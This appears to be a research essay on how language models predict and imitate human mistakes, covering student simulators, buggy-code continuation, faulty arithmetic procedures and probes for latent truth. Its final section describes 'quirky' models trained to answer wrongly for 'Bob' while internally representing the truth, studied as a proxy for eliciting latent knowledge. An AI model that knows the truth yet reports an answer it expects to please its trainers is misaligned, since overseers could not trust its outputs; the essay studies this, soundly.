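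Education software has long used this kind of update. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a method from the 1990s that estimates the probability that a student has mastered each skill and revises the estimate after every answer. The method allows for slips by students who have mastered the skill, lucky guesses by those who haven't, and learning along the way.

A language model can make such predictions without an explicit list of writer types or the writer's name. *Human Language Modeling* (2022) proposes predicting each document from a "user state" that summarises what the same person wrote before. An ordinary next-token predictor can use the same information if the earlier writing is in its context.

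### How hard it is to work out who is writing

In the 2023 exchange, Yudkowsky claimed that working out exactly who is talking is harder than being that person and talking. The imagined mind that predicts someone's next nonsense word might first have to read that person's entire social media history. He guessed that choosing whom to simulate would be more than a minor extra task, even for a mind that could already simulate anyone.

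For a coarse type such as "uses the faulty rule", the inference is easy, and there is a limit on what it can cost. A predictor that averages over types gives any text at least the probability that the correct type would give it, multiplied by that type's starting probability. Over a whole text, however long, not knowing the type therefore adds at most

log₂(1 / starting probability of the type)

bits to the total loss. For rule users this is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and nearly all of it falls on the first error. For a type that only one writer in a million belongs to, it is about 20 bits.

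This assumes that the predictor has already learned the types and how each behaves. Learning all of one writer's habits is much harder. If a writer has 200 unrelated habits, evidence of one doesn't help predict the others, so the predictor needs evidence of each one before it can predict it. If a habit appears only once in everything a person writes, the predictor can't learn it in time to use it.

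Most people also leave too little text for a model to learn their errors from it. One collection that Yang and colleagues use contains essays by 116,312 learners of English. The median learner wrote three essays, and a third of the learners wrote only one.

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) provides evidence on whether identifying a writer's rule is harder than following it. The paper turns 101 faulty rules documented by education researchers into programs that simulate students. In one example, a student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 by adding 8 and 5. Asked for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north, the same student would answer 11. Nine language models saw one such mistake and had to predict the student's answer to another problem.

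The models predicted the student's answer correctly 56% of the time when the new problem had the same form as the old one, and 40% of the time when the form changed. Adding the student's working to the context raised the 40% to about 46%. When asked for the right answer instead, the models solved 66% of the problems.

In another condition, the models read a description of the faulty rule, so they didn't have to infer it. Accuracy was only 32%, and seven of the nine models did worse with the description than with one example in a different form. A description can leave it unclear exactly where the rule applies, and post-training may discourage assistants like these from making mistakes on purpose. Still, the comparison doesn't support the view that finding the rule is harder than applying it.

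A single mistake can also fit more than one rule. A student who says that 4 cookies shared among 6 children gives each child 1.5 may always divide the larger number by the smaller, or the second number by the first. Even an ideal predictor would need another answer from the student to tell which rule they are using.

Yudkowsky's claim was about identifying an exact individual, and there it seems right. Predicting most recurring errors requires much less.

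### When errors come in groups

A model can predict an error it has never seen from a particular writer if that error usually accompanies others the writer has made. For example, someone who repeats one health myth may be more likely to repeat a second. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call a group of writers with such shared features a persona. They hypothesize that a model infers from the context whether the writer belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, and continues the text accordingly. This can work only if truthful writers share something, such as a style or agreement on certain facts.

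The researchers tested the idea on artificial arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for its "agent", the imaginary writer. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gave 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%. The researchers trained small transformers on these equations but left out one of the four operators for some of the agents, then tested how the models predicted those agents would use it.

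In one version, each agent shown to the model on all four operators was either truthful on all of them or untruthful on all of them. When a new agent was shown on only three operators, the model predicted truthful answers on the fourth if the agent had been truthful on those three, and false answers if it had been untruthful. In the other version, each fully shown agent was truthful on only two operators, and few agents were truthful on the same ones. The model then predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the fully shown agent most similar to it used the false meaning of the missing operator.

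The experiment shows that a predictor can use a few errors to predict many others, provided those errors occur together in the training text. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the label makes the task easier than it is in real text, where a model has to infer the writer from the words. They also made true and false answers about equally easy to compute.

Their evidence from a full-sized language model is weaker. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a model called Alpaca as it processed questions from *TruthfulQA*. Before Alpaca began to answer, the probe could predict whether the answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that adjusts for untruthful answers being more common. The model may have inferred something about the writer, or the activations may have reflected a false assumption in the question.

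Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some *TruthfulQA* questions raised its truthfulness on the others from 39% to 74%, although the training and test questions had no facts in common. But on a separate set of misconceptions, human raters found that truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in *TruthfulQA*, so some of the larger gain may come from learning to say no. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering truthfulness to 10% on *TruthfulQA* and 31% on the separate set.

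### Continuing errors that are already in the text

If a model infers a writer's reliability, mistakes in a prompt should lead to more mistakes in its output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports this effect in Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code. When the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs, such as loops that stop one step too early, Codex wrote worse code than it did after bug-free examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little.

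*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy prompts, but that their advantage was greater after clean prompts. The likely reason is that buggy code on the web tends to appear with more buggy code, and better predictors make better use of this pattern. The OpenAI researchers had chosen bugs of a kind that is common in public code, so they thought it unlikely that the models were confused by unfamiliar bugs. The test measured whether the new code worked, so it suggests that the models inferred a higher rate of error, but not that they learned which errors the programmer makes.

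*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with the model's own answers. Models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced some earlier totals with wrong ones, and counted a later turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose, including in larger models. The researchers describe this as drift toward "a personality that makes errors".

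An ideal predictor would also assign errors a higher probability after such a history. If 30% of the earlier totals were wrong at random, it would give the correct next total a probability of about 70%. Accuracy alone can't show whether the models estimated this error rate or the wrong totals disrupted their arithmetic. A better test would compare the probability they gave the correct total with the error rate in the history.

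The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. The models' reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers.

Models also often repeat a particular wrong answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on hard multiple-choice science questions after placing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of these answers, although the researchers had picked them at random from the options. People who have given a wrong answer often give it again, so a good predictor should repeat wrong answers to some extent. But *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that an incorrect earlier attempt makes a model more likely to repeat the same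 errors even when the text signals that the attempt is incorrect. A writer who knows that an answer is wrong is unlikely to repeat it, so inference about the writer can't explain the whole effect, and some of it may be plain copying.

A model can also reproduce a programmer's bug without learning anything about the programmer. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models real code up to a line that had once contained a bug. On average, a model completed 151 of these lines correctly and 149 with a bug, and 44% of the bugs were identical to the original. For GPT-4o the figure was 83%. The models may have memorised the faulty versions, since the code comes from public projects, or the mistake may be one that anyone could easily make at that point.

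### Simulators of real students

Yang and colleagues tested more directly how well a model could predict individuals, using records of 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They first fine-tuned a small language model on records pooled from many people in each field, so that it learned common mistakes. They then trained a separate copy on each person's earlier records and tested it on later ones. Each copy learned from 1,000 records in chess, but only 73 in English and 153 in mathematics.

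| | Chess | English essays | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Exact moves predicted | Match in rate and types of error | Exact answers predicted, from up to four options |
| *StudentSim* | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, given the person's profile | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Maia2, a model of human chess | 0.45 | – | – |
| The small model without this training | – | 0.51 | 0.49 |

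The simulators did best in all three fields, but in mathematics even they scored lower than a program that always chose the correct answer would. The students answered correctly in 70.6% of the test records, so such a program would score about 0.71 without predicting a single mistake. To show that a simulator has learned a student's errors, researchers would have to score it separately on the 29.4% of answers that were wrong.

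The essay score compares how many errors the simulator and the learner make per 100 words, in total and for each of seven types. If the learner makes ten errors and the simulator five, the similarity is 0.5. A simulator could get a perfect score without predicting where any error occurs or which word it affects. The score is therefore a reasonable test of whether a simulator has learned the rate and typical forms of a person's slips, but a weak test of whether it has learned person-specific errors.

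Chess provides the best evidence that a person's history helps predict their choices. In one position, three players chose three different moves. Maia2, which receives only a player's rating, predicted the same move for all of them, while the simulators predicted all three correctly. This is one selected example, but each player's average score came from 5,000 test positions. The comparison with GPT-5.4 was uneven because only the simulators received a list of Maia2's most likely moves. The gain over Maia2, about six percentage points, may come partly from the pooled training rather than the player's own games. Many of the moves were good, so the score measures how well the simulators predict a player's choices in general, not just mistakes.

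### What remains unpredictable

The chess simulators missed almost half of the moves. The test can't separate unpredictable slips from habits that the simulators failed to learn, because it compares each prediction with a single recorded move and doesn't show what the player would have done in the same position on another day.

The subtraction example has the same difficulty. No matter how many problems the context contains, the predictor assigns a probability of at most 95% to the rule's answer, even for a pupil who uses the rule. The pupil may depart from the rule at random in the other 5% of cases, or may abandon it whenever a problem involves money. A longer history would help only in the second case, and only if it included enough problems about money. Pupils also learn, so their old errors can become a poor guide to new ones.

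Repeated answers to the same question would help to measure how much is random. Suppose a player chooses each possible move x in a position with a fixed probability p(x). The chance of making the same choice on two occasions is then

r = Σ p(x)²

The best possible predictor always picks the player's most likely move. Its accuracy must lie between r, the rate at which players repeat their own choices, and √r. If r were 64%, for example, a predictor that used everything stable about the players would be right between 64% and 80% of the time. A simulator with 52% accuracy could therefore improve by at least 12 percentage points.

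Some of the necessary records already exist. In the mathematics data that Yang and colleagues used, about 5% of student-problem pairs include answers from more than one day. But a student may have learned the right answer in between, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a slip. A cleaner experiment would give people the same problems again without telling them how they did the first time.

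## Three ways to compute a wrong answer

A child who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column works out 82 − 25 by taking 2 from 5 in the ones column and 2 from 8 in the tens, and gets 63 instead of 57. The same child gets 87 − 25 = 62 right, because the larger digit is already on top in both columns.

A predictor can arrive at 63 in three ways. It may have stored 63 as an answer that people give to this question, it may run the child's faulty procedure on the digits, or it may compute 57 and then change it to 63. The output is the same in all three cases, but only the third uses the right answer.

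### What each way requires

A model can store an answer if it has seen it often enough. This works for a popular misconception, which people repeat in much the same words, but arithmetic has too many questions for a model to store every answer. There are 4,005 ways to subtract one two-digit number from a larger one, and the child gets 1,620 of them wrong. For three-digit numbers there are 404,550. A model that has only stored 63 as the child's answer to 82 − 25 cannot predict that the child will answer 73 to 92 − 25.

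To run the faulty procedure, a model needs the differences between single digits and a way to line up the columns. The procedure never borrows, and it works the same way on numbers of any length. For 1,000,003 − 4, it gives 1,000,001, whereas a child who subtracts correctly has to borrow across five zeros to get 999,999. The procedure also gives the right answer whenever no column needs borrowing, so a model that writes 87 − 25 = 62 may still be unable to subtract.

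To alter the right answer, a model needs to be able to subtract, and it needs a rule that turns each right answer into the child's. Here, the rule is to add twice the difference between the digits, in units of that column, wherever the bottom digit is larger than the top one. In 82 − 25, the bottom digit in the ones column is larger by 3, so the model adds 6 to the right answer, 57, and gets 63. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a third-grade pupil with the same habit who gets 351 for 325 − 74. The right answer is 251, and the tens digits differ by 5, so the rule adds twice 5 tens, or 100.

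This rule works on every problem the model can solve, but a model that has the differences between the digits gains nothing by computing 57 first, because those differences are already the digits of the child's answer.

### Errors that depend on the right answer

Other errors have no such shortcut. Suppose someone always writes the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so that 347 + 285 becomes 732 instead of 632. A predictor could avoid computing 632 by adding 100 to 347 before adding 285, but it would still need to be able to add correctly, including carrying. It would also have to know how many digits the true sum has, because 647 + 585 is 1,232 and this person would write 2,232.

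Few people have this habit, but someone inventing a wrong option for a multiple-choice test may well start from the right answer. Predicting random slips also requires the right answer, because they scatter around it.

Some real errors lie in between. One faulty rule that Chen and colleagues turned into a program is to borrow without reducing the next column. A student who does this gets 45 for 561 − 526, where the right answer is 35, and 124 for 408 − 384, where it is 24. The student follows almost all of the correct procedure, and each answer is too large by the amount borrowed. A model might either run this procedure or alter the right answer, since both take about the same amount of computation.

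### Children's faulty procedures

Much of the evidence that children's errors come from consistent procedures dates from the 1970s. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a student whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, the student wrote the carry digit in the answer and left out the units digit. On a word problem that required 2,975 + 1,828, he set up the sum correctly but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues found that students are generally good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

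In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) described each faulty procedure, or "bug", as a small change to the correct one. They developed this idea into a system meant to explain why a student makes a mistake as well as identify it. In algebra, researchers call such procedures mal-rules. According to *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Payne and Squibb described mal-rules in 1990 as incorrect procedures that students apply consistently, and found that some were far more common than others, even within one school.

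According to *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), the researchers credited a student with a bug only if it produced the student's answers to an entire test, digit by digit. Right answers count as evidence too. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, includes a learner whose answers to eight subtraction problems all follow from taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The learner gets only two problems right, the two that need no borrowing. Carelessness would not explain this pattern, and neither would difficulty with zeros, because three of the wrong answers come from problems without a zero.

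But real students are less consistent than the programs that imitate them. Brown and VanLehn proposed that a child who has never learned to borrow gets stuck on a column such as 2 − 5 and improvises a repair, such as swapping the two digits, skipping the step or giving up on the problem. Swapping the digits produces 63, while other repairs produce different errors from the same gap in knowledge. Ben-Zeev, who gives 63 − 29 = 46 as an example, also describes students as inventing procedures to get unstuck.

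If children choose their repairs afresh each time, their bugs should change. Brown and VanLehn found students who had the same bug several months apart, but they also had anecdotal evidence of students switching to a related bug within days, and a few examples of switches in the middle of a test. The first signs of this shocked them, because they had assumed a child's bugs would be as stable as a computer program's. By 1990 VanLehn was stating as a finding that students shift back and forth among bugs, in a passage that *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes. In 1980 the theory could generate only 22 of the 89 catalogued subtraction bugs, or 43 with an extension that Brown and VanLehn admitted was ad hoc.

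This instability limits what a predictor can learn. The predictor can often anticipate where a child will get stuck, but it has to divide its probability among several repairs. A child who cannot borrow doesn't have the number 57, so none of these repairs uses it.

A predictor may still need to allow for 57, because other children write it and the context may not show which procedure a pupil uses. SPC, the regional organisation that tested Year 4 pupils in the Pacific islands, recorded that 22.3% answered one subtraction question correctly and 7.7% took the smaller number from the bigger.

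A predictor that has to predict many pupils' answers could also save capacity by learning the correct procedure once and each bug as a small change to it, which is how Brown and Burton represented bugs. It would then contain the correct procedure and could use most of its steps without ever computing the right answer. Brown and VanLehn derived bugs by deleting parts of the correct procedure, but stressed that they were not claiming the child had ever known it. How a researcher or a model represents a bug may have little to do with how the child acquired it.

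### How to tell them apart

All three ways lead to 63, so one answer can't show which of them a model used. We can tell them apart with a varied set of questions, because each way fails on different ones.

| Test | Stored answers | Faulty procedure | Altered right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the model has never seen | Fails | Works | Works if the model can solve the problem |
| Long chains of borrowing | Fails unless the model has seen the problem | No harder than other problems of the same length | Harder, because the right answer is harder to find |
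| Likely mistakes | An answer that belongs to another question | A wrong digit in one column | The right answer, or an altered version of a wrong one |

Problems with long chains of borrowing are the most useful test, because the borrowing makes the right answer much harder to compute but doesn't make the child's wrong answer any harder. If a model accurately reproduces the child's answers on problems where its own subtraction fails, it can't be computing the right answer and then altering it. This test only works on models weak enough to fail at subtraction, and many current models aren't.

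Mistakes in imitating the child are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues describe a model that was playing the third-grader and answered 325 − 30 with 295, the correct answer, instead of 315, which the faulty procedure gives. The model could evidently subtract, but it may have dropped the faulty procedure and solved the problem normally, so the example doesn't show how it gets the child's wrong answers when it does give them.

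Chen and colleagues showed models one mistake by a student and had them predict the student's next answer. The numbers changed from problem to problem, so stored answers can't explain most of the successes. But the models did worse when the problem changed form, which suggests that they tied part of what they had inferred to the original wording.

Skill at solving the problems doesn't seem to be the main limit on predicting a student's wrong answer. Llama-3.3-70B and a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters solved almost the same share correctly, 70.4% and 70.1%. When the wording changed, Llama predicted the student's wrong answer 34.6% of the time and Qwen 56.4%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, which may help it work out the rule. If both models were altering right answers, they would have had about the same number to alter, so the difference would have to come from how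 well they found and applied the alteration.

Researchers can also look for the right answer inside the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered both the model's own answer and the correct one on arithmetic problems.

### Training models to make one error or ten

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns misconceptions from examples. Their program generates linear equations of 16 types and solves each one step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 mal-rules. In one mal-rule, the student multiplies only the first term in a bracket. The equation 2(x + 4) = 14 then becomes 2x + 4 = 14, and the student gets x = 5 instead of x = 3.

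The researchers used three assistant models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on 2,000 correct solutions per type of equation until it solved at least 90% of problems. They then trained it on wrong solutions and tested it on 500 problems of each type.

Models trained on one misconception learned to reproduce it, but became much worse at solving equations correctly, even on types of equation where the misconception doesn't apply. This may be because, if every example contains the same error, the training loss never penalises a model for predicting that error everywhere.

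Mixing in correct solutions largely solved the problem. One correct solution for every four wrong ones could be enough, and the models still reproduced the misconception 90% to 95% of the time where it applied. The correct solutions provided evidence of where the error stops, which the wrong ones had lacked.

Training on ten misconceptions at once had the opposite effect from training on one. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models got better at reproducing the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. The examples may also have given the models practice in algebra. The student who writes 2x + 4 = 14 does the rest correctly, and students with other misconceptions get that step right.

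This took more data than a class could supply. With 80 examples per misconception, the models learned only one of the ten to the researchers' standard of 90%. Web text resembles the mixed training more than the single-error training, since it contains many kinds of mistakes and many correct solutions. A base model is therefore less likely to apply one group's error to everybody.

Removing the worked steps had the clearest effect. When the training examples gave only the final wrong answer, reproduction stayed below 30%, even with 1,600 examples of a single misconception. One mal-rule multiplies only the second term in the bracket, so that 2(x + 4) = 14 becomes x + 8 = 14. Reproduction of this error was 90.2% at 400 examples with worked steps and correct examples mixed in, but below 1% without the steps.

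### Which of the three the results favour

Memorised answers can't explain why the models succeeded with worked steps, because the models reproduced each misconception on hundreds of test problems per type. Memorisation might explain why they failed without steps, since a model that has memorised wrong answers to its training problems has nothing to apply to new ones.

The failure without steps is also evidence against the idea that models produce the wrong answer by altering the right one. These models had just learned to solve the equations, so if the alteration were easy, they should have been able to learn it from final answers. But the amount to add depends on the numbers inside and outside the bracket. It is 2 in the first example, where x = 3 becomes x = 5, and c(a − 1)/(ab) for any equation a(bx + c) = d. Finding this formula from final answers alone is much harder than copying a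 line in which the student forgot to multiply.

A weakness of this argument is that a model that answers without writing any steps may not be able to find the right answer either, and would then have no right answer to alter. In the training on ten misconceptions, removing the steps also made the models worse at solving equations correctly.

When the models wrote out their steps, they followed the faulty procedure, at least on the page. They wrote the wrong line and continued from it with ordinary algebra, and the right answer never appeared. The text can't show how a model produces the wrong line, so the question about the whole answer also applies to this single step. The model might apply the faulty rule directly, or it might compute 2x + 8 internally and then change the 8 back to 4.

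The experiments also don't show whether a model can learn a misconception without first learning the correct method, because Liu and colleagues taught every model to solve the equations before introducing any errors. In principle it can, since a short computer program can subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column without any instructions for borrowing. A model trained from scratch only on the work of children who subtract this way would see no examples of borrowing. Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch and come closer to this test, but half of the solutions they trained on were right.

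### From a described misconception to an answer

Teachers often write the wrong options in multiple-choice questions to match particular misconceptions. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, used 1,857 school mathematics questions of this kind. They gave models a question and a description of a misconception, and asked which option a student with that misconception would choose.

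| Model | Solves the problem | Picks the student's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

All four models were much better at solving the problems than at predicting the mistakes. Even the scores for mistakes overstate how well the models understood the errors. Each question has four options, so a model that can rule out the right answer will pick the student's answer a third of the time by guessing among the other three. The two weaker models did only a little better than that.

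Better solvers were generally better at predicting mistakes, as expected if models predict a mistake by altering the right answer. But stronger models are also better at following a description and doing the remaining arithmetic, and four models are too few to separate these explanations.

Some of the failures come from ambiguous descriptions of the student's error. In one example, the question asks for a common multiple of 4, 6 and 12, and the student "identifies a multiple of a number but not a common multiple of a group". The options are 2, 12, 18 and 20, and the student chose 20. A fine-tuned Llama model reverted to the correct answer, 12, but even a perfect predictor would have trouble with this question, because 18 fits the description as well as 20 does.

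To improve the predictions, Ross and Andreas developed a training method called MISTAKE, which needs no examples of real students' errors. A model proposes three wrong answers to a question, infers a misconception that would lead to each, and then simulates a student with that misconception. For example, the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27. If the proposed answer is 17, the model may infer that the student takes the largest number to be the range. If the simulated student also answers 17, the inferred misconception probably explains the error. The researchers discarded examples in which the simulated student got the question right and trained the model on the rest, giving double weight to those in which the simulated student's answer matched the proposed one.

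The method combines two of the three ways to reach a wrong answer. When the model proposes wrong answers, it is given the right one. When it simulates the student, it is instructed to reason step by step as if it had the misconception, and no option is marked as correct. The method also needs the right answer to discard bad examples, even if the finished simulator works without it.

Llama's accuracy in picking the student's answer rose modestly, from 40.8% to 44.4%. The wrong answers it invented improved more. Of those it proposed directly, with the right answer in view, 22.6% matched an option the experts had written, compared with 37.1% of those that also survived the check against a simulated student. This suggests that a plausible human error is easier to find by asking what procedure would produce it than by looking for a number near the right answer. However, much of the improvement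 came from the check, since simulated answers did worse without filtering.

### Behaviour does not separate goals from errors

To call 63 an error is to claim that the child was trying to write 57. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nobody can establish such a claim from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour π:

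p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. Anything a person does is therefore compatible with any goals.

The child's subtraction has at least three such explanations. The child may want the true difference but not know how to borrow. Or the child may want to write down the difference between the digits in each column, and does this perfectly. The child may even want to avoid writing those digits, but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. All three explanations predict the same answer to every problem, including 63 for 82 − 25 and 62 for 87 − 25, so more problems won't help to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict the person perfectly and therefore has nothing left to learn from watching.

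Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanation that people want exactly what they do, and do it perfectly, is about as short as an explanation can be, because it needs little more than a description of their behaviour. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds very little to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

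A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to account for the size of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim rests on an argument rather than a proof, and the results about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The theorem that any goals fit any behaviour doesn't depend on the claim or on that assumption.

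A model can predict an error perfectly without representing it as an error, because the training loss depends only on how well the model predicts what people write. A model that predicts 63 can represent it simply as what this child does with these digits. Also representing that 63 is wrong, or that the child meant to write 57, would not improve the prediction.

This result applies only partly here, because arithmetic has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. A model that can subtract can detect that 63 is not 82 − 25. The theorem leaves open only what the child was trying to do.

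Training text also includes teachers' marks on the child's answers. To predict a cross next to 63 and a tick next to 62 on a worksheet, a model has to learn which answers teachers accept. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge one another irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. A model can learn to predict those judgments because people write them down. Learning to predict the people who correct the child's work, rather than the child's answers, may therefore lead a model to represent 63 as an error.

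## Whether the correct answer is present inside a model that gives the wrong one

Only one of the three ways a model can arrive at 63 for 82 − 25 requires it to compute the correct answer, 57, which it then alters. Researchers can look for 57, or for some sign that 63 is false, in the activations that each layer of the network passes to the next.

### What a probe can show

Most probes are linear classifiers, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

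score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on examples whose answers they know. For a truth probe, the examples are true and false statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome", and training raises the scores of the true ones. The usual measure of a probe's performance, AUROC, is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that always scores the false statement higher.

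A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about the truth, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answer. If the activations recorded only the digits of 82 and 25, a powerful enough classifier could still get 57 by doing the subtraction itself. Simple probes reduce this risk but don't remove it. When the larger digit in the ones column is on the bottom, the correct digit is 10 minus the child's digit (here 10 − 3 = 7), so a probe could find the 7 in a model that had computed only the 3. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, call high probe accuracy a low bar when the task is easy and there are many activations to draw on.

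Models also fail to use facts that they can state when asked. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. Between 2.5% and 37% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

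To show that a model uses the right answer to produce the wrong one, researchers must change or remove the right answer inside the model and check whether the wrong answer changes too.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose answers are right or wrong depending on a name in the prompt. They had in mind models that reproduce their trainers' labelling errors, as Christiano's human simulator does. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 models. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error when it contained "Bob".

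In the addition questions, for example, the model judges whether a stated sum is right. Bob accepts only sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 732 for 347 + 285. In the language-inference questions, the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never".

The researchers trained truth probes on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. If a model represents only the answer it is about to give, the probe's output should switch to matching Bob's answers. The probe may still match the truth when the model's output is wrong if the model also represents the truth. The score is the share of a gap that the probe recovers, as in Burns and colleagues' study of faulty teachers. Here the gap is between two AUROCs measured against the truth. The floor comes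 from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

The best method appended each of the two possible answers to a question and gave the probe the activations for both, recovering 89% of the gap on average. In a stricter test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The average floor was then 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

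The table gives this method's results for six of the 12 sets.

| Questions | What Bob's answer depends on | Gap recovered | Gap recovered, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The true sum | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | The true difference | 94% | 49% |
| Multiplication | The true product | 90% | 88% |
| Language inference | Negation words | 98% | 86% |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it lies east or west | 91% | 92% |
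| Is this review positive? | Words from a list of positive words | 92% | 92% |

Bob's arithmetic errors are alterations of the right answer, but he can make his errors about sentences, cities and reviews without using the right answer. The probes recovered the truth at least as well for the second group. A model can therefore represent the truth while making an error that doesn't depend on it, so finding the truth with a probe is poor evidence that the model produced the error by altering the right answer.

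Even the addition results are weaker evidence of this than they seem. To answer as Bob, the model needs the true sum, 632, to work out 732, but it doesn't need to represent whether "347 + 285 = 632" is true, which is what the probe detects. It could compare the stated sum with 732 without representing whether that sum is correct.

Probes on the middle layers transferred best from Alice to Bob. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the correct answer. The correct answer was still present in the final layer, where a new probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own prompts could find it almost as well as in Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867). The activations also showed which character the model was playing. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

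### Whether the quirky models use the truth

Before running the experiment, Mallen and colleagues wrote down several hypotheses. Under the "Chameleon" hypothesis, a model represents the truth, or a typical writer's answer, in every context and then adjusts it to fit the character, which is close to altering the right answer. Under another, the model represents both characters' answers in every context, whoever is speaking. Both hypotheses are consistent with a probe finding the truth in Bob's prompts.

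The researchers ran one kind of intervention. They reflected the activations along a probe's direction, so that a statement on the "true" side moved to the "false" side and vice versa, and measured how far the model still gave Bob's answers. Reflecting along the line between the average activations for true and false statements changed the output much more than reflecting along the direction found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier. A direction can therefore be good for detecting the truth but have little influence on what the model writes.

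This test is inconclusive for Bob. The effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. In early layers the answers fell to chance whichever direction the researchers used, probably because the reflection produced activations unlike any the network normally handles. Mallen and colleagues suggested testing the Chameleon hypothesis more directly by changing Alice's answer inside the model while it is answering as Bob, but left this to future work.

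The main limit of the study is that its models also learned to give the right answers. Each model saw correct answers from Alice to the same kinds of question, with only a name to indicate which answer to give. Such training would favor computing the correct answer whenever the model sees a question. A person who has never learned to borrow in subtraction has no correct method alongside the wrong one.

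The fine-tuning also left the original weights in place and trained only a small add-on. Training all the weights instead lowered the best method's result on the easy-to-hard test from 76% to 69% (without the largest model). The researchers doubt that a model could keep every character's answers available in every context, since the activations don't have room for them all.

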